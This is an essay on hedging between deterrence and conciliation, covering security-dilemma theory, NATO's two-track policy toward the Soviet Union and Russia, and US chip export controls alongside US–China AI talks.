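Governments easily miss this condition because they know their own intentions. At Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Acheson agreed and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO proved that Soviet leaders planned aggression.

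By 1978 Jervis thought most American decision-makers had come to see that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and he thought this partly explained détente. He cited a survey in which 36 per cent of US military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

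If a state can defend itself with forces that are little use for attack, it can become safer without making its rival less safe. Two peaceful states can then recognize each other by the weapons they buy. They will also have some warning if one of them becomes aggressive, because it will have to build offensive forces first. The obvious arms control agreement between them is a ban on the weapons most useful for attack.

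Most weapons can be used for both attack and defense. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but the French could have stopped it with a concentrated reserve of their own tanks. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Even a line of forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another.

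Jervis suggested asking whether a weapon can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications and fixed guns pass this test, while heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery do not. Most forces fall in between, and the answer often depends on geography and how a state plans to use them.

Peaceful states may also want offensive forces. Defence may be too expensive if attackers have a large advantage, or a state may need to retake lost territory or help an ally. NATO had to prepare for both retaking territory and helping allies in 1967, and its strategy of flexible response also called for forces that Soviet planners could reasonably find threatening.

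Neither side could stop a nuclear attack, but each could destroy the other in reply, so neither could gain by striking first. Jervis argued that this had the same effect as giving the defender an advantage, because both sides could be secure at once.

Some types of weapon were still more reassuring than others. Land-based missiles could retaliate against cities, but they could also attack the other side's missiles. Submarine-launched missiles were better suited to retaliation alone, since they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. Each side could therefore build submarine-launched missiles without forcing the other to respond. Jervis conceded that this would not hold if leaders believed they could fight a limited nuclear war or that more missiles brought political advantages.

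A state can even gain by making its rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Soviet leaders would have less reason to fear a first strike and so less reason to launch early. The United States would, however, lose some of its power to coerce them.

Defensive forces address one of the three types of spiral that Van Evera distinguishes, the type he traces to the security dilemma. They may do little to stop the other two, which have different causes and solutions.

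### Rivals who are both greedy and afraid

The worked example includes only two kinds of rival. In 1992 the political scientist Charles Glaser extended the spiral and deterrence models by treating greed and insecurity as separate traits. A greedy state wants more than it needs to be safe, and some states are both greedy and insecure. Threats may restrain such a state's greed, but they also increase its fear, and concessions may calm that fear while encouraging the greed.

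This kind of rival needs both deterrence and reassurance, so a government might choose the two-track policy even if it understood the rival perfectly, and not only as insurance against misjudging it. The government would still have the same problem of finding forces that could deter the rival without frightening it.

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, shows how hard it can be to tell defensive motives from offensive ones. The Soviet missiles in Cuba look defensive if Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and offset American nuclear strength. Historians later found evidence that he also wanted to use them to put pressure on the West's position in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But Jervis thought Khrushchev cared about West Berlin largely for reasons that look defensive, since he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and prop up the East German government.

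Some frightened states may also be impossible to reassure. In what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but they cannot both be safe, for example because each feels safe only with a larger army than the other's. Jervis warned that trying to conciliate a state that cannot be made secure could be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. In the worked example, the loss from conciliating a security-seeking rival would then be far greater than 1, and the talks would be worth less.

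### Keeping both tracks

Talks can weaken deterrence if they lead a government to neglect its forces. If this raised the two-track policy's loss against an expansionist from 3 to 9, the policy's largest regret would be 7, no better than that of strength alone.

A government can also become too attached to the benefits of cooperation. If its rival thinks the government can't risk a breakdown, the rival can demand more by threatening to walk out. Jervis's example was de Gaulle, who got his way in the European Common Market by threatening to break it up. Jervis also argued that a state gains from giving its rival a larger stake in cooperation, even if the rival gets all of the benefit, but only if the rival does not become much better able to threaten the state later.

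Trouble in one track can also end the other. Suppose the allies pursue both tracks with a security-seeking rival, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a crisis will end the talks for good, leaving them with strength alone and a loss of 8. That risk raises their expected loss from 3 to 5 (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8). If the strength track ended while they faced an expansionist, perhaps because voters stopped paying for it, they would be left with conciliation and a loss of 10.

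Either track can change in response to events. Jervis advised states facing some kinds of security dilemma to show that they could respond to both friendship and hostility. A rival would have little reason to behave better if its conduct never affected what it was offered. After an invasion, for example, a government could slow its concessions but keep talking about how to avoid an accidental war.

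### Learning what the rival wants

A hedge is more useful if it also helps a government find out what kind of rival it faces. In the worked example, allies who were certain the Soviet Union was expansionist would gain 1 by dropping the talks. If they were certain it wanted only security, they would gain 2 by switching to conciliation.

A state's claim that it wants peace is weak evidence, since an expansionist state can say the same. In a 2005 book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the idea that states can earn trust through costly signals. These are concessions that a trustworthy state would make but an untrustworthy one would not, because it would lose too much by making them. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side.

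Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state loses 4 points by cutting its forces. A trustworthy state that expects to gain 6 from cooperation will make the cut. An expansionist state that expects to gain only 3 by lulling its rival will not, so the rival can tell which kind of state made the cut. But if the expansionist expects to gain 7, both kinds will make the cut and the rival will learn nothing. The method works only if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

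Rosato (2021), in *Intentions in great power politics*, is much less hopeful. He calls his position "intentions pessimism" and examines several periods, including the Bismarck era and the end of the Cold War. According to İrfan (2023), in *BOOK REVIEW*, Rosato concludes that states cannot abandon their suspicions and learn to trust each other.

If Rosato is right, governments have a stronger reason to hedge, because they can never be sure which simpler policy would be safe. But his argument also makes the talks less valuable. Soviet leaders were also judging NATO's intentions, and if they could never trust its assurances, talks would do little to calm them. The two-track policy's loss against a security-seeking rival would then be more than 3, and perhaps nearly as high as the 8 for strength alone.

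In the debate that Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe, some scholars answer this pessimism by arguing that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to be believed without risking too much. The evidence for this is limited. Yoder and Haynes noted that little empirical work existed on how states build trust, and they tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Players in a laboratory do not risk their country's survival, so even clear results would be an uncertain guide to how governments behave.

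A better reply is that states can cooperate without being certain of a rival's intentions. Writing about arms control, Jervis accepted that nobody can remove the possibility of war without a world government. But states can break a large agreement into small steps and check each one before taking the next. If the rival cheats, the loss is small, and the rival gives up all the later benefits. In the worked example, the allies could change course once their estimate of the chance that Soviet leaders were expansionist fell below 22 per cent.

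Talks may also help by exposing misunderstandings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. A plausible reason is that two governments can allow for a mistake if both know about it, but a government that doesn't know what its rival thought it saw may not understand why that rival has become hostile.

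All of this takes time, and some states have more time than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait for an aggressor to make its intentions clear. Austria had powerful neighbours and would already have been in serious danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself. Even a state that can wait will not reach a permanent answer, because its rival's leaders may change their minds or lose power.

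## How did the policy fare against the Soviet Union and later Russia?

NATO pursued both deterrence and détente through the tenures of four Soviet leaders, from Leonid Brezhnev to Mikhail Gorbachev, until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The alliance described its policy in similar terms after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Cold War ended in a peaceful settlement largely on Western terms, but the later confrontation led to the largest European war since 1945.

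### The offer of 1968 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia

In June 1968, ministers from the countries in NATO's defence programme, which France had left, met in Reykjavik and followed up on the Harmel Report's promise to study force reductions. NATO's *Mutual And Balanced Force Reductions* (1968) invited the Soviet Union and other East European countries to discuss cuts that would be reciprocal, substantial, balanced in scope and timing, and consistent with "the vital security interests of all parties".

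That last phrase at least recognized that Soviet leaders might have something to fear. But the offer was a weak signal of peaceful aims. The ministers also declared that NATO should not reduce its overall strength except as part of mutual cuts, so they gave up nothing by making the offer, and an alliance with aggressive plans could have made it too.

Soviet leaders had a more urgent problem in Czechoslovakia, where the Communist Party under Alexander Dubček had relaxed censorship and promised freedom of speech and a stronger parliament. On the night of 20–21 August 1968, Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops invaded the country.

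NATO's *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968), a confidential draft from October, concluded that the main Soviet motive for the invasion of Czechoslovakia was "a defensive concern" about the erosion of the Warsaw Pact and the socialist bloc, since reform might spread to East Germany, Poland and even Ukraine. It also concluded that Soviet leaders had very probably seen no significant risk of a military clash with the West.

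The drafters believed that the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia largely out of fear, but this did not make the allies feel safer. The allies had not known of the decision to invade until the invasion began. Soviet leaders had also misjudged the Czechoslovaks, apparently expecting a prompt change of leadership and some popular acceptance, and they might misjudge NATO as well. The drafters could not rule out an attack on Romania or Yugoslavia. Because they trusted Soviet judgment less than before, they prepared to strengthen deterrence and wanted the allies to keep making clear what would follow an attack on a member.

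The ministers held their year-end meeting in November, a month early. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1968) promised better-equipped forces, faster mobilization of reserves and additional national units for NATO's commanders. It also eased the old worry about 1969 by recording the French foreign minister's reminder that his government thought the alliance must continue as long as it appeared necessary, unless East–West relations changed radically.

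According to Brosio (1968), allied governments had reduced their contacts with the five invading countries by early September. They had cancelled or postponed high-level and military visits, kept their diplomats away from most social functions and stopped most cultural events. They also thought it was the wrong time for bilateral disarmament talks. But scientific and student exchanges could continue, and normal trade was almost unaffected.

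The most important setback was the cancellation of an American–Soviet summit on strategic nuclear weapons. The White House had planned to announce on 21 August that President Johnson would visit the Soviet Union. It dropped the announcement, and the arms talks did not begin until November 1969.

The October paper assumed that the goals of defence and détente needed no redefinition. It advised against pressing for force reductions just then, because eagerness would suggest that the allies were unwilling to face what had happened. The technical studies would continue until a better moment.

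In April 1969 the ministers again recalled the Harmel Report's "dual task" and the Reykjavik offer, in a communiqué printed in Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament. NATO (1969) listed possible subjects for talks with the East, from advance notice of military manoeuvres to oceanography and tourism. The ministers renewed their offer in May 1970 in NATO's *Declaration on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970).

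The diplomatic freeze lasted less than a year, but Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia until 1991. This was a reasonable result for the allies, because the crisis had interrupted the talks without ending them, but a worse one for Czechoslovaks. NATO's strength protected its members, but the Soviet Union's penalty for invading a country outside the alliance was mostly cancelled visits and delayed negotiations.

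### How talks about troop cuts kept American troops in Europe

The strength track also had opponents in Washington. In May 1971 Senator Mansfield proposed to cap funding at 150,000 US military personnel in Europe after the end of that year. Time's *The New Attack on Presidential Power* reported that this would halve the American force there.

On 14 May, Brezhnev invited the West to start negotiating force reductions. President Richard Nixon's supporters could now argue that a unilateral cut would give away something the United States could trade. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, made this case in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. On 19 May, the Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 36, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 53*.

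A press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1971) concluded that the Russians had unwittingly helped Nixon, because many senators thought it foolish to give the Kremlin something for nothing. Nixon had also recruited former presidents and secretaries of state to oppose the amendment, so Brezhnev's speech probably does not explain the whole 25-vote margin.

In this episode the prospect of talks protected the strength track, although the talks themselves, held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, never produced a treaty. The two sides could not even agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in central Europe. *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, contends that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, tacitly admitted that force reductions had never been the objective. If that is right, a suspicious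 Soviet leader had some reason to regard the Western offer as a manoeuvre.

The preparations for Vienna also showed how hard it was to prove that NATO's forces were defensive. NATO's *Compendium of MBFR Material*, a digest of the alliance's papers on force reductions, records a 1972 argument about this. Staff officers thought NATO would have "a clear advantage" in a public debate over which side's forces were offensive. The British representative drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence and saw no useful purpose in separating offensive weapons from defensive ones. The US representative also opposed a public debate, partly because NATO might have to reveal secrets to refute the Warsaw Pact's replies.

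According to the West German representative, Warsaw Pact troops were positioned where they could attack more easily than defend, while NATO's troops would have to redeploy extensively before attacking. The Dutch wanted "forces for defence only", so that neither side could attack with any prospect of success. Jervis recommended a similar arrangement six years later.

Even balanced cuts could have made the defender less safe. A Danish paper examined Schleswig-Holstein, the part of West Germany next to Denmark, where NATO's forces were already marginal. It found that if NATO lost one brigade there and the attackers started with about the same strength as before, their attack would very likely succeed. A defender needs a minimum number of troops to hold a front, however many the other side cuts elsewhere.

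### Berlin and Helsinki

The talks achieved more when each side had something specific that the other wanted. Soviet leaders wanted a European security conference that would confirm the 1945 borders. The allies wanted secure access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. *MBFR and the Conference on European Security*, a US government collection of documents, shows that the allies made the conference wait for a Berlin settlement.

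Willy Brandt, who became West German chancellor in 1969, added a second incentive. In the Moscow Treaty of August 1970, his government accepted Europe's existing borders as inviolable, but he would not seek ratification until the Berlin talks succeeded.

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the Berlin agreement on 3 September 1971. The Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would move unimpeded. The Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not a constituent part of West Germany, though the two could develop their ties. Soviet leaders thus gave up much of their ability to put pressure on the city, where they had caused crises in 1948 and from 1958. No comparable crisis over access occurred afterwards.

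It is hard to say how much of this came from NATO's policy. Berlin Policy Journal's *Useful Principles* argues that Brandt could not have approached the East without NATO's strength and solidarity behind him. That is plausible, but Brandt also took risks that the Harmel Report had not required. In 1967 West Germany held that a settlement must include a solution to the German question. Brandt accepted Germany's division for the time being, hoping that closer contacts would make it easier to overcome.

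The wider conference ended in the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. Nixon and Kissinger had doubted that it would achieve much, according to the State Department. Soviet leaders obtained a statement that frontiers were inviolable, while Western governments obtained promises on human rights and a clause allowing frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement. The signatories also agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, a subject on NATO's 1969 list.

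Many Western critics thought that the Helsinki Final Act rewarded Soviet conquest. Soviet leaders expected little trouble from its human rights provisions, and Dobrynin later recalled Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko assuring his colleagues that they were masters in their own house. But Soviet and East European dissidents used the text to press their governments to honor the commitments they had signed. The police broke up many of their groups, so the immediate gains were small. Even so, their work helped keep attention on the commitments until a Soviet leader was willing to take them more seriously.

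### The SS-20s and the 1979 missile decision

While diplomats negotiated, both alliances kept arming. Von Bremen, in *Imagining the Third World War*, cites an estimate that in 1975 the Warsaw Pact had about 43,000 tanks to NATO's 14,000, including reserves. A CIA paper from the same year gave only 25,100 and 6,000. The totals depended on what one counted, but NATO was heavily outnumbered in tanks by both estimates. The gap in troops was much smaller, about 950,000 to 790,000.

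From 1976 the Soviet Union also deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. It could strike anywhere in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. Soviet planners could regard it as a replacement for ageing missiles with the same targets. But Helmut Schmidt, Brandt's successor, feared that if the superpowers' long-range arsenals cancelled each other out, Soviet leaders might doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones.

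On 12 December 1979 the allies decided to place 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) in Western Europe from 1983. At the same time they offered to negotiate limits on such weapons. The 1979 missile decision went beyond the Harmel Report, which had not made defence depend on progress in talks. The number of missiles would now depend on what the negotiators achieved, and there was a deadline.

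Some of the new weapons were poorly suited to reassuring the Soviet Union. A Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes. American officials said it could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners doubted this and feared a strike on their command posts before they could respond. The cruise missiles would take hours to arrive, so they were less useful for a surprise attack. In the terms of the worked example, the allies had chosen arms with a high *k*, the damage that arms do to talks.

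On the day of NATO's decision, a small group of Soviet leaders approved the invasion of Afghanistan. Some historians think they felt free to go ahead partly because détente was already failing and they had little left to lose. If so, the deterrence half of NATO's policy had made the détente half less able to restrain them. But they were mainly worried about losing control of a friendly government in Kabul, so they might well have invaded anyway.

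Talks on the missiles began in Geneva in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any. The following summer the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods and drafted a compromise under which the United States would give up the Pershing II and each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. Neither government accepted it. Meanwhile, huge crowds in Western Europe demonstrated against the coming deployment, so Soviet leaders could hope that Western voters would stop it without any Soviet concession.

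### The autumn of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet intelligence officers had been watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, under a programme called RYaN. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

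Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. If he had recommended raising it, each side's precautions might have confirmed the other's fears.

How close this came to war remains in dispute. A secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent. There is better evidence for a military alert than for panic in the Politburo, but an alert based on a mistaken belief is dangerous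 even if top leaders don't share that belief.

On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva missile talks. The two-track policy's pursuit of strength had now plainly damaged the talks.

Reagan, however, had begun to rethink his view of the Soviet Union. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention, without being soft on them. In January 1984 he made a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. Soviet diplomats took part in a conference on reducing the risk of surprise attack, which opened in Stockholm the same week. The missile talks had stopped, but these other contacts gave both governments a way to return to negotiations.

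Negotiations on nuclear weapons resumed in March 1985, just as Gorbachev took power. In February 1987 he agreed to make a deal on the European missiles without first resolving the dispute over Reagan's missile-defence programme. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's bases.

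### What the archives show about Soviet intentions

Since 1989 historians have read Warsaw Pact war plans in the archives of former member states, along with some of the Soviet leadership's records. The plans emphasized offense. In a 1979 exercise that the Polish government made public in 2005, Warsaw Pact forces used large numbers of nuclear weapons and advanced to the Rhine within days. But the scenario for this exercise, like similar ones, began with a NATO attack. Historians have found no plan showing that Soviet leaders had decided on an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe.

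These documents help explain why each side found the other so threatening. Soviet officers remembered 1941, when Germany invaded and fought its way to Moscow, and they intended to fight the next war on enemy territory. A NATO general who saw the forces needed for this could not tell whether they were meant for a counterattack or a conquest, because the plan to reach the Rhine would have looked much the same in either case.

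Soviet leaders could also be cautious. In December 1981, as the Polish government prepared to suppress the Solidarity trade union, the Politburo discussed sending in Soviet troops. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, argued that they should not be sent even if Solidarity came to power, because he feared that Western economic and political sanctions would be very hard on the Soviet Union. The record of that meeting suggests that the prospect of losing trade and contacts could restrain Soviet leaders when NATO did not intend to fight.

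Good information about NATO did not necessarily reassure Soviet leaders. Rainer Rupp, an agent for East German intelligence inside NATO headquarters, passed on many of the alliance's secret papers. He later said he had told his handlers in 1983 that NATO was not preparing to attack. Yet Soviet commanders continued to plan for a Western attack, and the RYaN intelligence program continued to collect supposed warning signs. Intelligence officers abroad had reported such signs partly because Moscow asked for them, even when they did not believe the danger was real.

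The archives give more support than many Western officials expected to the view that Soviet aims were defensive, but they do not show that NATO could safely have disarmed. Soviet leaders may have had no plan for an unprovoked invasion because deterrence made such an attack pointless. Many key Russian military files also remain closed.

### Who deserves the credit?

Critics of détente argued that the Soviet Union had used it as cover for a military build-up. The Belgian general Robert Close made a version of this argument in a 1975 book described by von Bremen. He claimed that Soviet forces could reach the Rhine in 48 hours and blamed détente for persuading Western European politicians and voters that they no longer needed to prepare for war. Other senior NATO officers replied that he had misrepresented the situation.

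The SS-20s, the tanks, and Soviet interventions in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan give this argument some support. But part of the evidence for the build-up later weakened. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, roughly half its earlier estimate, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Other pressures besides détente also held down Western defence budgets. Von Bremen points to the end of the post-war boom, inflation and rising costs. The Vietnam War had also turned many Americans against military commitments.

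Defenders of the policy credit it with the eventual settlement. Jamie Shea, a NATO official writing for the Atlantic Council (2018), says the Harmel Report led directly to the force-reduction talks and gave NATO a mandate for the détente that produced Helsinki. He also credits it with strengthening the consultation among allies that later supported the INF negotiations. He concedes that Brandt and Nixon were powerful forces in their own right, and calls the report "the connective tissue" of these efforts. His account explains how the allies stayed together more convincingly than it explains why Soviet policy changed.

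There is a fairly strong case that the policy worked on missiles. If the allies had abandoned their own missile deployment in 1983, they would have had nothing comparable to exchange for the SS-20s. Without the offer to negotiate, West European governments might have lost the domestic argument for accepting the missiles.

Under the third explanation, Gorbachev deserves most of the credit. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking NATO for anything in return. A Soviet surprise attack would have needed these divisions, so withdrawing them was the kind of costly signal Kydd describes. In 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A year later he accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and the two alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and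 aircraft.

We can't compare the policy's results with those of an alliance that used only threats or only concessions against the Soviet Union, so its effect is hard to measure. A peaceful year could mean that deterrence worked or that the Soviet Union never meant to attack. But we can compare how Soviet leaders responded to the policy at different times. In 1983, Andropov responded to NATO's combination of missiles and negotiations by walking out of the talks. Four years later, with the missiles in place and the same American proposal on the table, Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. NATO's policy had changed much less than the Soviet leadership had, which suggests that the change in leadership better explains the treaty.

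Gorbachev made his choice while the Soviet economy was stagnating and military competition was making it harder to reform. He could also risk large military cuts because Soviet nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, and years of dealing with Western governments had given his advisers reasons to think that none was coming. The two-track policy probably kept a settlement available until a Soviet leader wanted one, but it deserves little credit for producing that leader.

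### Deterrence and dialogue with Russia

NATO returned to combining deterrence with détente after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The allies suspended practical cooperation with Russia but kept political channels open. At their Warsaw summit in 2016, they agreed to strengthen their defences while remaining ready to talk, a strategy that the Berlin Policy Journal essay places "in the spirit of the Harmel report".

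To strengthen deterrence, the allies sent multinational battalions totalling about 4,500 troops to Poland and the three Baltic states. European members and Canada raised defence spending by 3.8 per cent in 2016 and an estimated 4.3 per cent in 2017. The allies kept the deployments small partly to comply with the 1997 NATO–Russia Founding Act, in which they had said they would not permanently station substantial combat forces in new member states.

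These battalions were plainly too weak to invade Russia, so they met the test of looking defensive. In war games that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, before the battalions arrived, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital within 60 hours. The battalions could not have stopped such an attack for long, but they were meant to ensure that Russia would have to fight troops from many allied countries, including nuclear powers, from the start.

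The talks were also limited. The NATO–Russia Council, which had stopped meeting after the annexation, reconvened in 2016 and met five more times by late 2017. Diplomats exchanged briefings on exercises and discussed air safety over the Baltic. This was useful for preventing accidents, but the allies ruled out normal relations while Russia kept its position on Ukraine. France and Germany led separate negotiations on the fighting there, and the resulting Minsk agreements never brought a lasting ceasefire.

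By December 2021 Russia had massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine. It demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and withdraw its forces from the countries that had joined since 1997. The United States and NATO rejected these demands but offered to discuss missile deployments and military exercises. President Joe Biden threatened severe sanctions but said he was not considering sending American troops to defend Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

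NATO's hedge arguably did not fail, because it never covered Ukraine. Before the invasion, Biden had put the chance of American troops fighting in Ukraine close to zero. That left sanctions and Ukraine's own resistance to deter Russia, and Russian planners seem to have expected Kyiv to fall within days. The allies had accepted the same limit in 1968, when they strengthened their own defences but did not defend Czechoslovakia.

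This defence of the policy is too generous. In 2008 the allies declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join NATO, but gave no date and no protection in the meantime. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that this and other Western moves threatened Russia's vital interests and provoked the war. Whether or not he is right about Russian motives, a promise without protection was a poor hedge. It could alarm a frightened Russia, and it gave an expansionist one a reason to attack before Ukraine was protected.

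Other evidence suggests that fear of a NATO attack was not Russia's main motive for invading Ukraine. In July 2021 President Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, the alliance's land border with Russia more than doubled, yet Russia had already moved many troops from that frontier to Ukraine. Putin may still have feared the political loss of a neighbour, as Soviet leaders did in 1968. That fear is hard to calm without sacrificing the neighbour's independence.

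The policy's deterrence side was probably too weak for a rival like Putin's Russia. After 2014 the allies could have armed Ukraine more heavily, imposed harsher sanctions and reduced their dependence on Russian energy. Instead, Germany supported a new gas pipeline from Russia, and in 2021 the European Union still bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia. Putin could reasonably doubt that European governments would bear the cost of the sanctions they threatened. But nobody knows whether stronger measures would have deterred him or led him to invade Ukraine sooner.

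Russia sent its army into Georgia in 2008 and into Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but during those years it did not invade Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which had joined NATO in 2004. This contrast between NATO's members and their neighbours is the closest thing to a controlled test of deterrence, and the result is encouraging. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the allies admitted countries they thought they could commit themselves to defending, and Putin may simply have wanted Ukraine more than Estonia.

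## How has the United States combined chip controls with AI talks?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. The controls have grown into a large body of law, although President Donald Trump loosened some of them. The talks lapsed after that one meeting and resumed only in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel (a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents).

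### The first controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued its first rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, so a slow link between chips can waste much of their speed.

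The rules also covered the machines that make chips. Companies needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that produced advanced processors or memory, and Americans needed one to support such factories in other ways. BIS also applied the controls to chips made abroad with American technology, because Chinese companies could otherwise have ordered them from factories in Taiwan.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing score as the company's A100 but a slower link, so it needed no licence. On 17 October 2023 BIS stopped testing for link speed. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did some weaker chips with a lot of processing power for their area. BIS also extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. Nvidia then designed the H20, which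 had fast links but less than half the A100's processing score.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rules | Licence needed for China, 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Yes |

BIS said it wanted to stop China from using the chips for weapons and surveillance. But three weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim, saying the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

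### One meeting in Geneva

In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo agreed with her Chinese counterpart to exchange information on how the United States enforced its export controls. American officials could use these exchanges to explain the controls but did not offer to bargain over them. On 15 November, four weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI.

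American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese team. The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. That day, Biden also announced higher tariffs on a range of Chinese goods, doubling the rate on semiconductors to 50 per cent.

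The two governments later discussed a second round of talks but had not held one when Biden left office in January 2025. Biden and Xi did reach one agreement on AI, stating in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Biden's last rules

Sixteen days after that statement, on 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it faster. China's own AI chips need this memory, and three companies in South Korea and the United States made nearly all of it. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need special licences.

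In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports worldwide. Buyers in 18 close partner countries could have imported chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Most other countries could each have imported computing power equal to up to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, although some trusted companies could have exceeded that limit. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

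BIS issued a narrower rule for chip factories the same week. A factory had to presume that any advanced processor it made was a restricted AI chip unless it could show otherwise. This made it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through another firm and hide what they were for.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain. The old rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, leaving companies unsure which of its provisions still applied.

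### Licences for the H200

Trump also changed which chips China could buy. In 2025 his administration stopped and then restarted sales of Nvidia's H20. That December he said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case, instead of usually refusing them, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

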